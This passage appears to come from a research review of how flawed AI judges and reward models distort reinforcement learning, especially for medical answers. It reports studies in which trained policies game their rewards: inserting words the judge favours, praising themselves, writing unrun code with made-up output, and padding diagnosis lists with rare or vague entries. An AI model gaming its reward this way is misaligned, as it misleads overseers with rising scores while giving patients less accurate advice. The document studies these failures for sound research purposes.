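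Reversed subsets also occur without deliberate corruption. Afsharrad and colleagues tested their reward models on RM-Bench, a second benchmark, which separates easy, normal and hard comparisons. The model trained on the original human labels averaged 0.654, with 0.862 on the easy comparisons and 0.418 on the hard ones. A model trained with preference strength as a soft label averaged 0.588, with 0.902 on the easy comparisons and 0.225 on the hard ones. It scored the wrong answer higher in more than three-quarters of the hard pairs, nearly the rate at which Judge S mislabels interactions. Random noise alone would have pulled that score towards 0.5, so a score this far below 0.5 suggests that the model consistently favours something other than the better answer.

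## How training exploits errors in the reward

The hypothetical Judge S preferred the wrong answer on 80% of drug-interaction pairs. A policy trained on its labels can end up wrong even more often, because reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whichever answers score higher rather than reproducing the judge's error rate. Within the objective, only the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this shift.

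### From a frequent error to the usual answer

For two possible answers, Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best policy reduces to

odds of the correct answer = starting odds × e^(reward gap / β)

where the gap is the correct answer's reward minus the wrong answer's. On interactions, Judge S's labels produce a gap of −1.39, the same size as in the warfarin example. From an even start, a β of 1 only reproduces the 80–20 split in the labels, and any smaller β exaggerates it. The judge's frequent error becomes the policy's usual answer.

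A starting model that already gives the correct answer most of the time has some protection, which weakens as β falls:

| Correct answers before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 69% | 36% | 3% |
| 99% | 96% | 86% | 28% |

In the second row, a model that warned nine in ten patients about the bleeding risk would warn roughly a third of them after training with β at 0.5. Lee and colleagues' setting corresponds to a β of about 0.05, at which even the model in the last row would almost never give the warning. Real training stops well short of the optimum these figures assume, so the table shows the direction and strength of the pressure on the model, not the warning rates to expect.

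By the same arithmetic, training improves accuracy where the judge is usually right. If the judge errs at random on 20% of pairs, the reward gap is +1.39 in favor of the correct answer. With β at 0.5, a policy initially equally likely to give either answer then gives the correct one 94% of the time. Because training amplifies the judge's majority verdict on each kind of question, it can reduce the effect of scattered mistakes while reinforcing recurring ones.

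This calculation involves only two fixed answers. A real policy can also learn to produce other text that wrongly earns a high reward. The reward then keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls, which researchers call reward overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) worked out scaling laws for it in RLHF with learned reward models. Most newer experiments use a simpler reward, in which a judge or a program passes or fails each answer, so that researchers can deliberately introduce an error and compare the reward with the truth.

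### Random errors and the index J

A pass-or-fail judge has two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it passes, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers it fails. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine them in an older statistic called Youden's index:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. This is also the difference between the average reward of a correct answer (0.9) and that of a wrong one (0.2). A perfect judge has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. If J is below 0, wrong answers get a higher average reward than correct ones.

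For training with GRPO and no drift penalty, Rad and colleagues derive how p, the share of wrong answers to a given prompt, changes over time:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the only term that can be negative, so its sign determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. Its size affects how fast this happens, and the researchers estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Under this equation, nothing changes when p is exactly 1, because if the policy never writes the warning about warfarin, the judge has no such answer to reward.

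Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small 2024 model, to write Python programs while randomly flipping some of the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The size and type of the errors also mattered. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a J of 0.3 in this experiment, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the rewards were correct.

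More training may not close such a gap if the objective penalizes drift from the starting model. Correct answers earn J more reward than wrong ones on average, so the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If correct and wrong answers start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the best policy answers correctly 86% of the time when J is 0.9 and 65% of the time when J is 0.3.

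The equation applies to a single prompt, so the average J can be positive even when J is negative on some prompts. Suppose Judge S graded answers one at a time and was equally likely to misgrade correct and wrong answers. Its J would be 0.90 on ordinary questions, −0.60 on drug interactions, and about 0.83 overall. In theory, the policy would then improve on ordinary questions and get worse on interactions. In practice, learning on one subject would also affect the other, as with the reward model.

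### Delay, plateau and collapse

Random errors in the reward don't consistently favor any feature of an answer, but an error that recurs with some feature can teach the policy to produce it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked every answer exactly, and the researchers then added one chosen error to the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which started at about 21% and 16% accuracy.

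| Error added to the reward | Final accuracy, Qwen | Final accuracy, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
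| Passes any answer containing the name of a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the judge marked correct answers in one format wrong, the policy stopped using that format and kept learning. Even a judge that marked every correct English answer wrong caused only a longer delay, because Qwen began to answer in Chinese. The policy can adapt this way only if the judge accepts some other kind of correct answer. If a judge marks every answer on a subject wrong, the policy gets no useful signal on that subject and cannot improve.

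Systematic false positives did much more damage. When a polite opening word triggered them, the policy added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound. Soon nearly every answer passed, so hardly any scored above its group's average and learning stalled. Accuracy plateaued far below what the same model achieved with correct rewards.

The programming-language rule caused a collapse because the word came with a different way of working, in which the policy wrote code that was never run and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measured such associations by averaging the advantage that a perfect judge would have given to all answers with a given feature. They then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. One phrase appeared in 5.9% of the starting model's answers and was linked to slightly worse ones. Rewarding it did no harm, and the policy finished at 89% accuracy.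 Another phrase had almost the same link to worse answers but appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's answers, and the policy rewarded for using it finished at 2%.

The judge's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A judge that passed near misses on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors at the start than one that passed them on both sides, but the policy trained on the one-sided judge did worse. How consistently the judge rewarded a flaw also mattered. When the programming-language rule applied only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy stopped exploiting the rule. The main pattern held for the larger OLMo3-32B.

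A medical judge that overrates a confident tone might only stop the policy from improving if the policy's confident answers are usually right. It could do far more harm if confident answers tend to leave out warnings. This is an inference from results on arithmetic tasks, since Egashira and colleagues did not test medical answers.

### Wrong labels that match the policy's own mistakes

The researchers in that experiment chose their errors arbitrarily, but a medical judge may well share the misconceptions of the model being trained. The closest test of this comes from mathematics. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own earlier wrong answers as the reference answers. The model then earned the full reward for repeating the recorded mistake and nothing for answering correctly.

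Wrong labels made the model less accurate in Zhu and Kang's experiments, although earlier researchers had used a version of this data and concluded that such labels hardly mattered. Zhu and Kang checked the data with GPT-5 Pro, other tools and manual inspection, and excluded 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers because they were right. Training on wrong answers to the remaining 12,769 problems left the model 9.0 percentage points less accurate on the MATH-500 test than training on correct answers did, and 8.5 to 10.0 points less accurate on competition problems. It worked no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in the required box. The loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

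The reward averaged 149% higher on the wrong labels than on correct ones, because the model already tended to produce those mistakes. A developer who watched only the reward would therefore have picked the worse run. The model's answers also became less varied, and when given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training. Zhu and Kang describe a confirmation bias loop, in which rewards for familiar mistakes make the model less likely to try anything else.

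Human errors had a similar effect in a second experiment, in which models translated questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples, then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original set and, separately, on the corrected one. The models trained on the original set were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate. This result is important because the mistakes occurred naturally and the models were large.

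Zhu and Kang also tried a statistical correction, but it did not recover the lost accuracy. They used one of the methods derived by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, which adjust training for a judge's known error rates. These methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Zhu and Kang supplied the true share of wrong labels in the maths data, but whether a label was wrong also depended on the question, and an overall error rate does not show which questions are affected.

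For the warfarin question, the corresponding case is a policy that often answers that the two drugs are safe together and a judge that accepts this answer. The reward would look good from the first training step. Whether the loss in medicine would be similar in size is unknown, and Zhu and Kang limit their findings to tasks with definite answers.

### Which flaws the policy finds

Judges that grade open-ended answers have many flaws, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced one bias at a time. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise of the answer itself or a specific layout. The policy was Qwen3-4B and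 both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model.

The researchers tested the four biases on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and the other from HealthBench. The policy exploited six of the eight combinations. These are the HealthBench results:

| Feature that earned a bonus | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Phrases of blessing | 68 | 43.2 |
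| Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The starting model scored 42.8. The first two biases removed most of the benefit of training, and self-praise left the policy worse than it began. The policy never exploited the layout bonus on these prompts, probably because it rarely produced that layout. It found a feature sooner when that feature already tended to accompany good answers early in training. Self-praise usually accompanied weaker answers, which may explain why the policy took so long to find it. A short run would have missed this bias, the most harmful of the three.

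All the planted biases concern style and wording, so this experiment doesn't show what effect a factual error about a drug would have. Another limitation is that the HealthBench scores come from an AI judge.

Which flaw a policy learns to exploit depends as much on how often it already produces the flaw as on how readily the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, call the product of these two rates exposure. They measured it for 14 kinds of worthless answer to maths problems, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against seven judges. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the policy first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. In only six of those 12 runs was it also the kind the judge accepted most often. In one set-up, the policy exploited a kind the judge accepted 61% of the time rather than one accepted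 90% of the time, because the policy wrote the first kind several times as often.

Training exploited errors in the reward only on hard problems, because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group and so reinforces a passing answer more when fewer others pass. If one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, but if six pass, each gets only 0.58. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that passes is often the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it strongly.

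A shared medical misconception would meet all these conditions, because the policy often writes the false reassurance, the judge usually accepts it, and the policy seldom earns a reward on that question with a correct answer. This is also an inference. Lyu and colleagues also had to fine-tune the policy to produce worthless answers, because it originally wrote them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Without that fine-tuning, it exploited no errors in 300 steps. However, Gupta and Joshi review runs in which policies learned on their own to give the empty answers that some judges accept.

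### Why accuracy measured before training may not last

A judge's error rate depends on the answers it receives, and training changes those answers. Suppose a judge passes every correct answer and fails every wrong one, except those that claim the drugs "act on different systems". If 5% of the policy's wrong answers contain that claim, the false positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95. Training rewards the claim, and once 90% of wrong answers contain it, the false positive rate is 90% and J is 0.10, although the judge has not changed.

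Egashira and colleagues observed such a shift when the judge accepted answers that were close but wrong, with the false positive rate climbing to almost 100% by about step 50. Another run, which Gupta and Joshi review, used the policy's own most common answer to each question as the reference. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Training runs on medical rubrics with a weak judge have shown the same trend.

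A judge can do well on typical answers and poorly on contentious ones, even with a reference answer to consult. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare answers with a reference on 2,000 items, half of them with correct answers. They also built a harder set from cases on which strong judges disagreed. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 93% on the first set to 73% on the second, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 83% to 55%.

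Accuracy on the benchmark roughly predicted whether training would improve the policy. Gupta and Joshi found that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while those at 92% or more improved it. Random errors alone do not easily explain the decline. On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, an accuracy of 81% means a J of 0.62, and random errors at that level should have slowed learning rather than reversed it. The judges' errors were probably systematic, or became more frequent as the policy changed. Both figures come from maths and reasoning tasks with reference answers, so they do not establish how accurate a medical judge needs to be.

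A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against two judges on hard problems. The policy exploited the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and the judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept the worthless answers that the policy tended to write.

### When an imperfect judge is good enough

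Several studies have found that training can still work when many of the judgments are wrong. Lv and colleagues (2025), whose work Gupta and Joshi review, reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Plesner and colleagues (2026) reversed the rewards for every answer in up to 15% of answer groups in programming tasks, and the policy's best result stayed within two points of the error-free run. In a third study, incomplete software tests passed some faulty programs, which raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed accuracy on separate problems.

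Gupta and Joshi trace most of the apparent conflict with Zhu and Kang to the type of error. Lv and Plesner reversed rewards at random, so their policies had no recurring mistake to learn, and the incomplete tests had no gap that the policy exploited. In Zhu and Kang's data, the wrong labels consistently rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. A judge with many random errors can therefore still train a good policy, and a judge with few errors can ruin one if those errors are systematic.

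Training can tolerate only a limited number of random errors, too. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Replacing a 30-billion-parameter judge with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the best reward from 0.87 to 0.70.

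An AI judge of medical answers probably makes several types of error at once. Occasional misreadings are close to random and should mainly slow training. A preference for a reassuring tone is a flaw the policy can exploit on any question. A knowledge gap affects only some questions, but on those the judge rewards the same false statement every time.

The evidence for these parallels with the maths and programming experiments is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most involved mathematics, and few policies exceeded 32 billion parameters. Results from Qwen2.5-Math-7B are especially hard to interpret, because it gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 even when its rewards were random. When given the first 60% of each problem in that test, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, which suggests that it had seen the problems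 before. Zhu and Kang used this model for their main experiment, but they found similar losses on competition problems published after its release. None of these experiments made a judge err about a drug and then had clinicians read what the policy learned to write.

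## What happened when models were trained on AI feedback

Several research groups report that training medical models on AI feedback improved them. Some had physicians or other people score the results, while others relied on a second AI judge, which may share the preferences of the AI that gave the feedback.

### A Chinese medical chatbot

*HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early medical chatbot trained on AI feedback. The researchers wanted it to combine the strengths of ChatGPT and real doctors. ChatGPT wrote long, well-organised answers but seldom asked the patient anything. Doctors asked questions and made diagnoses, but their online replies were short and hurried. The researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 226,000 examples from both sources.

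The fine-tuned model then wrote several answers to each prompt, and a judge such as ChatGPT scored them for informativeness, coherence, human preference and factual accuracy. To assess accuracy, the judge could consult a real doctor's diagnosis. The researchers trained a reward model on the scored answers and used it for reinforcement learning.

Physicians compared HuatuoGPT with other models on 100 single questions and 50 longer conversations. GPT-4 scored the models out of 10 on the same 100 questions and on 100 conversations. BenTsao and DoctorGLM are earlier Chinese medical models trained without reinforcement learning.

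| Opponent | Task | Physicians preferred HuatuoGPT | GPT-4's score for HuatuoGPT | GPT-4's score for opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenTsao | Single questions | 100% | 8.68 | 3.47 |
| DoctorGLM | Single questions | 98% | 8.56 | 4.09 |
| ChatGPT | Single questions | 52% | 7.73 | 7.64 |
| GPT-4 | Single questions | 10.5% | 7.06 | 8.26 |
| DoctorGLM | Conversations | 86% | 8.72 | 5.63 |
| ChatGPT | Conversations | 58% | 8.42 | 7.85 |

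The physicians and GPT-4 agreed on the winner in every row. HuatuoGPT clearly beat the two older medical models and clearly lost to GPT-4. Its lead over ChatGPT is less certain, because a 29 to 21 split (58% of 50 conversations) could easily be due to chance.

None of these results isolates the effect of AI feedback, because none compares HuatuoGPT with the same model before reinforcement learning. Its wins could come from the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison only with a few example answers, in which the model asked the patient follow-up questions after training with AI feedback but not before. This is useful in a medical chatbot, but so few examples can't show whether its diagnoses became more accurate.

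### Tests with simulated patients

In *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the feedback. They labelled 4,000 pairs of replies in three ways, then used direct preference optimisation to train a separate copy of one fine-tuned Chinese medical model on each set of labels. In a typical pair, a doctor had written one reply and ChatGPT the other.

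The first method asked GPT-4 which reply was better. The second had GPT-4 score each reply from 0 to 2 against rules that experts had drawn from a flowchart of a medical consultation. A rule counted for much less if the reply had skipped an earlier step, and the scores also reflected how the conversation continued. In the third method, GPT-4 wrote a plan for each patient's consultation and chose the reply that fitted it better. If neither fitted the plan, GPT-4 wrote a third reply, which was labelled as better than both.

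Dou and colleagues tested the policies with a method from medical schools, where actors called standardised patients learn a script and answer only what the student asks. GPT-4 played 72 patients from a Chinese textbook, following a script for each case, in conversations of up to five rounds. The researchers scored the conversations by hand against checklists of the important symptoms, the necessary tests and the correct diagnoses.

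| Source of the labels | Symptoms found | Tests recommended | Diagnoses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.8% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4 alone | 6.6% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 with experts' rules | 24.1% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4 with its own plan | 32.1% | 58.6% | 67.5% |

All three sets of labels improved the policy's diagnoses on a test that people scored. But GPT-4's unaided labels made the policy worse at finding out the patient's symptoms. GPT-4 tended to prefer ChatGPT's replies, which rarely asked questions, and the policy learned to ask fewer. Such a policy would be poorly suited to the warfarin question, where the right advice depends on details the patient hasn't given. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a Qwen model, the three methods ranked in the same order on symptoms and diagnoses.

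GPT-4 scored the policies on two sets of recorded conversations by checking how much of the real doctor's reply each policy's reply contained. By this measure, the policy trained on GPT-4's unaided labels matched the one trained with experts' rules on one set and beat it on the other. The two tests measure different skills, but anyone who had used only the GPT-4 scores would have missed the drop in symptoms found.

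When every rule counted equally and the score ignored the rest of the conversation, the policy trained with rules did only about as well with simulated patients as the one trained on GPT-4's unaided labels. Part of the planning method's success came from new text rather than better judgments, because GPT-4 wrote a third reply for around 60% of the pairs. A policy trained only on those pairs found 54.5% of symptoms but became worse than the starting model at answering direct questions.

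The checklists give a model credit for covering the right points but do not count false statements, so the experiment does not show whether the models that diagnosed better also made more things up. Dou and colleagues list hallucinations as a problem for future work.

### Answers that people preferred but found less satisfactory

Training on AI feedback can make answers both more appealing and less correct, as an experiment on general prompts shows. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model for Chinese and English on labels from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT. For each of 18,500 prompts, gpt-3.5-turbo compared nine answers from several models. It read each pair in both orders and wrote out its reasoning before choosing.

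People checked 500 of gpt-3.5-turbo's preference labels for each main type of prompt, leaving out ties. The labels were 78% accurate on open questions and 48% accurate on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 50%. The model did not always identify the right answer, and it tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers.

The researchers then tried a hybrid method for multiple-choice and maths prompts, using answers already known to be correct:

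1. The judge extracts the final result from each answer and compares it with the standard answer.
2. Every correct answer beats every wrong one. Two wrong answers count as a tie, and the reward model learns nothing from that pair.
3. The judge compares the reasoning of the correct answers, step by step, to rank them.

| Type of prompt | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Accuracy, hybrid labels |
|---|---|---|
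| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Maths | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Other | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| All | 58.6% | 68.4% |

The method left the last two types of prompt unchanged. It raised the cost of labelling a prompt only from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan, if the standard answers already existed.

After training, a team of about 20 outside annotators evaluated answers to 240 Chinese prompts without knowing which model had written each one. They chose the better of two answers and decided whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful. In the table's last column, 50% would mean that the annotators liked the trained and starting models equally.

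| Model | Satisfactory answers | Preference over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | – |
| Ordinary labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Ordinary labels, middle of training | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Ordinary labels, late in training | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Hybrid labels, middle of training | 65.0% | 56.9% |

By the middle of training with ordinary labels, people preferred the policy's answers more often than before, but the share they found satisfactory had fallen by 4.58 points. The trained model added detail, which improved answers that were already right but also gave it more chances to be wrong, as two examples show. When asked for the cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, both the starting model and the trained model gave the right total, but annotators preferred the trained model's answer because it showed the working. When asked for the next line of a classical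 Chinese poem, the starting model supplied it, while the trained model added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately, and annotators marked its answer unsatisfactory.

With hybrid labels, the share of satisfactory answers rose by 2.08 points instead. On 240 prompts, that is only five more satisfactory answers than the starting model gave, so the gain could be chance. Ordinary labels led to 11 fewer, and this decline is better supported because it reached 20 answers late in training and also appeared on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, maths and programming. After 360 steps, the average benchmark score had dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 with ordinary labels but was still 47.3 with hybrid ones. Longer training lowered the scores of both trained models while the reward kept rising.

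The hybrid labels may not explain the whole difference. The policy trained on them also used about 1,000 extra pairs that taught it to refuse harmful requests. Without those pairs, its best benchmark average was slightly higher (47.8 against 47.5), but the annotators did not evaluate that version. Better labels also didn't always improve the answers. The maths labels became much more accurate, but the policy still answered only five of the 20 maths prompts satisfactorily.

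Checking only the reward models would have shown almost no difference between the two methods. The reward model trained on ordinary labels agreed with 85.0% of held-out labels, and the one trained on hybrid labels with 85.7%. Only 59% of gpt-3.5-turbo's labels were right, so such high agreement means that most of its mistakes followed a pattern the reward model could learn, most likely the preference for detail and style.

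### Weak and strong judges in medical training

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the fullest experiment on how the quality of the judge affects a model trained on medical prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, on 12,519 medical prompts using rubric rewards and group-relative training. The rubrics came from a public collection generated by language models. Two runs differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with published weights. A second pair of runs made the same comparison with science prompts.

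To find out which rewards the policy deserved, the researchers had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same rubrics to its answers. This reference panel played no part in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. The strong judge agreed on 92.1%, with 4.8% false positives and 3.2% false negatives. These error figures are shares of all judgments, rather than of the criteria that did or did not deserve credit, so they cannot be used to calculate the index J.

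Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts and identified the criteria for which the judge gave it credit then but not 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected, giving more weight to the more important criteria.

Under the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run. By the end, the panel found that the policy's answers lacked most of what it was newly rewarded for. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. For larger medical policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak judge also started at about 39% and rose by about 25 points.

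The researchers also tested the two medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 applied the clinicians' criteria, so these scores also come from an AI judge.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The two policies improved by similar amounts until step 200. The one trained with the weak judge then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the other kept improving until step 350 and stayed close to its peak. The weak judge's reward kept rising after its policy had stopped improving, and continuing to train on that reward caused the loss.

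The "weak" and "strong" judges differed only modestly in how well they agreed with human experts. On about 3,200 medical judgments, the researchers scored each AI judge by how well it reproduced the experts' passes and failures. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. A difference of about four points in agreement with experts thus accompanied a very large difference in wrongly credited criteria. However, the experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models, not answers from a model trained to satisfy the judge.

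The strong judge also matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so the panel may have been wrong in some of the cases where the two disagreed. Requiring all three models on the panel to reject a criterion reduces that risk, but it can't remove errors that all three share.

### What the judges wrongly credited

Across the medical and science runs, the panel rejected 53,447 credits. GPT-5.4 described why the judge had been wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main types. The table illustrates these types with examples based on the warfarin question.

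| Type of failure | Share | Warfarin example |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a bleeding warning and a call to the prescriber. The answer only suggests the call. |
| The judge supplies something the answer leaves unstated | 34.6% | The answer recommends a blood test. The judge assumes that it has explained the bleeding risk. |
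| The answer covers a related point or the general topic, but not the required one | 29.4% | The answer warns that antibiotics can upset the stomach. The judge accepts this as a warning about the interaction. |

A judge can make any of these mistakes even if it knows the medicine, because the criterion provides the medical fact. The weak judge made about seven times as many as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The stronger judge therefore read more carefully but still made all three types of mistake. An AI model also sorted the mistakes, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

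### Noticing when the policy stops improving

Running a panel of three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a check that uses only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each test question. They then measured the probability the policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. If the policy has learned to meet the rubric without seeing it, the answers should be about as probable without the rubric as with it.

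The gap between them closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within the four runs. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing in the middle of training, at about the time the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's own reward was highest at or near the end of training, so it gave no sign of that peak. Tracking the gap can help a developer choose when to stop training, but it can't reveal errors in the rubric. For example, if a rubric required an outdated dose, the gap would narrow as the policy learned to recommend that dose.

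In the same test, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, it started at 0.25 and never got above about 0.38 during training with the weak judge. The policy could therefore do much of what the rubrics rewarded when it was shown which points to cover.

### When the rubric leaves things out

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three panel models compare answers from the policy trained with the strong judge with the untrained model's answers on 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the panel switched from preferring the trained policy with the rubrics to preferring the untrained model without them.

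Without the rubrics, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On the scale for factual correctness, 5 means one or two minor errors and 3 means three or four. The average answer fell from about 5 to about 4. The overall rating of medical answers fell more than twice as much with the weak judge as with the better one.

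The likely reason is that the rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content, and less than half of that to whether the answer was medically correct. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

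For the warfarin patient, such a rubric might reward a bleeding warning, advice to call the prescriber and an explanation of each drug. An answer could include all three, add that the combination is safe for short courses, and still get full marks. The judge would have applied the rubric correctly, because the rubric has no criterion that penalizes calling the combination safe.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. When the policy satisfied more of the criteria for including content, its answers to the same prompt also tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the policy may simply have said more. A patient who acts on a false claim is still in danger, but the remedy is different from the one for a policy that has learned incorrect medical information. Establishing the cause would require training on rubrics with different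 weights, which the researchers leave for later work.

Another reason for caution is that the rubric-free judges had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medicine, but it favoured the untrained model's shorter answers. The judges' preference for the untrained model was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's answers grew less in length. They preferred it on 57% of the 718 prompts without a tie, and the factual rating fell from 4.78 to 4.36.

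Each configuration ran only once, so the size of these effects could change with a different random seed. Three AI models judged the trained policies' answers to be less accurate, but no clinicians read those answers, and the models might share a bias against long ones.

### Rare diseases and vague diagnoses

An AI judge can reward a bad answer even when it has been given the correct one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to diagnose 959 cases from pathology, the study of diseased tissue. The model read a patient's history and a description of the tissue, then listed up to ten possible diagnoses and proposed further tests. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B, was given the true diagnosis and checked whether it was on the list.

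The reward depended on where the true diagnosis appeared:

reward = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

Here i is the position of the true diagnosis, n is the length of the list, and τ controls how quickly the reward falls as i increases. The policy earned nothing for a list without the true diagnosis, and it received a small bonus for proposing useful tests. For the first stage of a case, the researchers set τ to 0.8. In a list of five, the reward is then 0.715 if the true diagnosis is first and 0.205 if it is second.

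The policy found two ways to gain reward without diagnosing better. First, it added rare diseases to the list for every case, including diseases that the patient's sex ruled out, because a few training cases did have unusual diagnoses. The reward formula does little to discourage this, since adding five diagnoses after a correct first choice only lowers the reward from 0.715 to 0.713. Second, it named categories so broad that the judge accepted them as matching the true disease, much like the loose matches in the rubric experiment.

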